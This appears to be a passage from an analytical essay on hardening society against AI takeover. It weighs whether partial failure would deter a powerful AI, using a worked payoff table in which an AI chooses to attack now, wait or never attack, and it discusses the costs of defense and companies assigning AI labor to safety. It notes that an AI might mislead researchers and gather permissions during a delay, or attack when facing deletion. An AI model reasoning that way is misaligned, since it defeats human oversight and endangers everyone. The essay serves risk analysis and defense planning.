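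These objections are much stronger against hardening a whole society than against protecting a few keys. The critique still supports trying to harden society, because the defenses would protect people from anyone's AI. They would stay in place even if a careless user stripped the safety training out of an open-weight model.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary AI company, points out that if AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, those months would produce more than six years of progress. But the AI that is waiting may also be the one doing the research, which would give it eight months to mislead the researchers and collect more permissions.

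### Would partial failure deter a powerful AI?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin hopes that an AI in an already powerful position would not attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. Carlsmith's account of when AIs go rogue is useful for testing this. On this account, an AI attacks if its best way of seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative. That depends on the AI's chance of success, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means, and how much it would mind failing.

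Suppose, for illustration, that the AI values full control of the world at 1, being shut down at 0, and its present position at 0.5. If it waits two years, it has a 90% chance of keeping that position, and by then it will have enough robots for an attack to succeed 95% of the time.

| Option | Value in a soft world | Value in a hardened world |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Never attack | 0.50 | 0.50 |
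| Wait two years, then attack | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the soft world, the AI attacks immediately. In the hardened world, it would rather never attack than attack now, as Buterin expects. But it would most like to wait two years and then attack, so hardening delays the attack without preventing it. If people used those two years to hold its later chance of success down to 50%, waiting would be worth only 0.45 to the AI, and it would not attack as long as the defenses kept up.

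The result also depends on how patient the AI is and whether it expects to be replaced. An AI that cares much more about the near future than the distant future has less to gain from waiting. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next month gains nothing from waiting or doing nothing, so it might attack even with a 2% chance of success. Deterrence fails against such an AI, but the defenses would still stop 98% of its attempts.

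The AI would decide whether to attack based on its own estimate of its chances. An AI that put its chances at 80% when they were really 40% would attack in the hardened world if it had no better option. People could correct its estimate by publishing details of their defenses, but those details would also help it find the gaps. A superintelligence would probably judge its chances more accurately, and it might find weaknesses that people don't know about.

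Buterin's argument also depends on a partial failure leaving the AI worse off. Kokotajlo objected that the AI might win a longer war anyway. If a strike that leaves survivors lets the AI win a month later, the value of attacking in the hardened world is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.4. So the argument holds only if survivors keep enough power to punish the AI.

Deterrence is easiest when the AI already has almost everything it wants. If it valued its current position at 0.95, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1, a 94% chance of success would not make the attempt worthwhile. By that stage people would have lost most of their control, and deterrence would mainly save their lives.

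Hardening could also reduce what people would have to offer an AI in a deal. In the earlier example of three AIs considering a takeover, the one that wanted as many resources as possible would report the other two for about 20% of the future if it thought people were 90% likely to keep the deal. If hardening cut the takeover's chance of success from 60% to 30%, that AI would accept about 10%.

### What defense costs

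Money and skilled people devoted to defense can't also go to alignment. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* therefore gives defense a low priority for now. It argues that the AIs most worth defending against will be broadly superhuman, that people will need similarly capable AIs to stop them, and that the defending AIs will be able to work out the defenses themselves. Until AI has made AI software research at least three times as fast, the company in the paper's plan would focus on warning people about the danger, preparing to use AI for safety research, and securing its own systems.

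That advice may already be out of date for the leading companies, since Cotra's calculation implies that software progress at Anthropic has roughly tripled. It also fits some defenses better than others, because a future AI could write a proof about code in an afternoon but could not make a billion masks that quickly. Cotra told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines are prime candidates for early work, because they take a long time to build and AI may be better at suggesting a plan than at running it for a year. Fist and colleagues add that a lack of knowledge holds back biological attackers more than defenders, who mostly need factories and equipment. AI supplies knowledge sooner than it supplies factories, so waiting for it would favor the attackers.

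Alignment researchers and ventilation engineers are mostly different people, so alignment and hardening compete more directly for charitable money, politicians' attention and computing power than for staff.

Hardening can also create false confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI attempts a takeover, and hardening cuts the attempt's chance of success from 50% to 40%. The overall chance of a successful takeover falls from 5% to 4%. But if reassured leaders skip safety checks and the chance of an attempt doubles to 20%, the overall chance rises to 8%. Even an increase from 10% to 12.5% would bring it back to 5%, cancelling the benefit.

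A trusted AI may also end up controlling the defenses. Buterin worries about this with surveillance, but some of his proposals have the same weakness. A wearable device that makes medicines and injects them automatically would protect its owner from a plague, but an AI that controlled its updates could use it as a weapon. Masks, window screens and simple filters don't carry this risk because they have no software to reprogram.

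### Putting the companies' own AI to work on defense

Several researchers want AI companies to do much of the defensive work with their own AI. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed that a cautious company with aligned AI should partner with governments to deploy it for "defense/deterrence/hardening". He hoped that safe systems would spread widely before dangerous ones, attract more resources and then help build their own successors, keeping cautious developers ahead.

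*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* asks companies to pledge a substantial share of their AI's work to alignment, governance and d/acc. It acknowledges that each company might agree if its rivals did, but fear falling behind if it acted alone. The essay cites OpenAI's promise to give research on aligning superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured. That is now a poor precedent, because OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

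Cotra's version focuses on what she calls "crunch time", when AI has begun to accelerate AI research but people can still control it. Companies would then move much of their AI labor from building better AI to alignment, biodefense and cyberdefense. In October 2025, she said the leading companies' safety plans all included something like this, but none had committed to how much labor they would move. She guessed that a company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety.

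The number of AI workers available could decide whether a response comes in time. A defensive project that needs 5,000 years of skilled work would take a hundred AI workers 50 years, while 50,000 would take about five weeks if they could divide the work evenly. Few projects could be sped up that much, since vaccines need trials and factories take time to build, but much software work might come close.

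Cotra sees several ways the plan could fail. It needs at least six months to a year between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable. If that took only days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time. The AIs might also excel at AI research but be mediocre at everything else. A law could require companies to spend half their computing power on safety, but inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to judge what counts, and a private agreement among the companies might break competition law. She thinks the most likely failure is that companies under pressure from rivals don't move enough AI to the work. She therefore proposes that they gradually raise the share of AI devoted to it and report that share.

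Outside groups may be unable to make up the difference. A charity with billions of dollars could try to rent AI for defense, but the leading company might keep its best model to itself or charge far more than usual. Cotra suggests that a charity could prepare by owning chips or shares whose value rises with the price of computing power.

Fist and colleagues want the government to set risk thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would move researchers and computing power from automated AI research to resilience, safety and wider use of existing AI, under a plan that kept the company commercially viable. This resembles Cotra's proposal, except that the company doesn't choose the trigger. Somebody would still have to enforce it.

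Figures on current spending are sparse. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard* reports that Project Glasswing has $100 million in funding and that Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Even if the project had spent all the money, each vulnerability would have cost less than $10,000 to find, not counting repairs. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on a national system to detect new pathogens. Neither figure shows what share of its AI labor any company devotes to defense, which Cotra wants companies to report.

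### Weeks, years or nothing

Researchers could find out whether hardening gains weeks by timing both the attackers and the defenders. If a version of Zero Energy with a verified core held out against GPT-6.2 Astra for a month instead of less than a day, and its defenders took a week to notice the intruder and shut it out, the extra time would be useful. Governments could time their own responses in unannounced drills that include finding the culprit and getting permission to act, since a response planned to take six weeks may take twelve.

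Hardening would buy years only if the defenses kept working as attackers improved. If the same network, with regular updates, held out for a month against each new generation of AI, defenders would be keeping pace. If it instead held out for a month, then a week, then a day, the gain would end within a few model releases. Evidence that robots could not run power stations and chip factories without people would also suggest a gain of years, at least against an AI that wanted to keep running after it took over. Several failed takeover attempts by weaker AIs would suggest the same, provided that people fixed the weaknesses those attempts exposed.

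Hardening would gain nothing if attackers could take over the hardened network as quickly as the ordinary one, perhaps by using permissions that somebody had given them. It would also gain nothing if every realistic response took longer than the delay, or if officials who had received months of good advice from an AI never raised an alarm about it. In that last case, even a longer delay would not help, because the officials would not have begun to respond.
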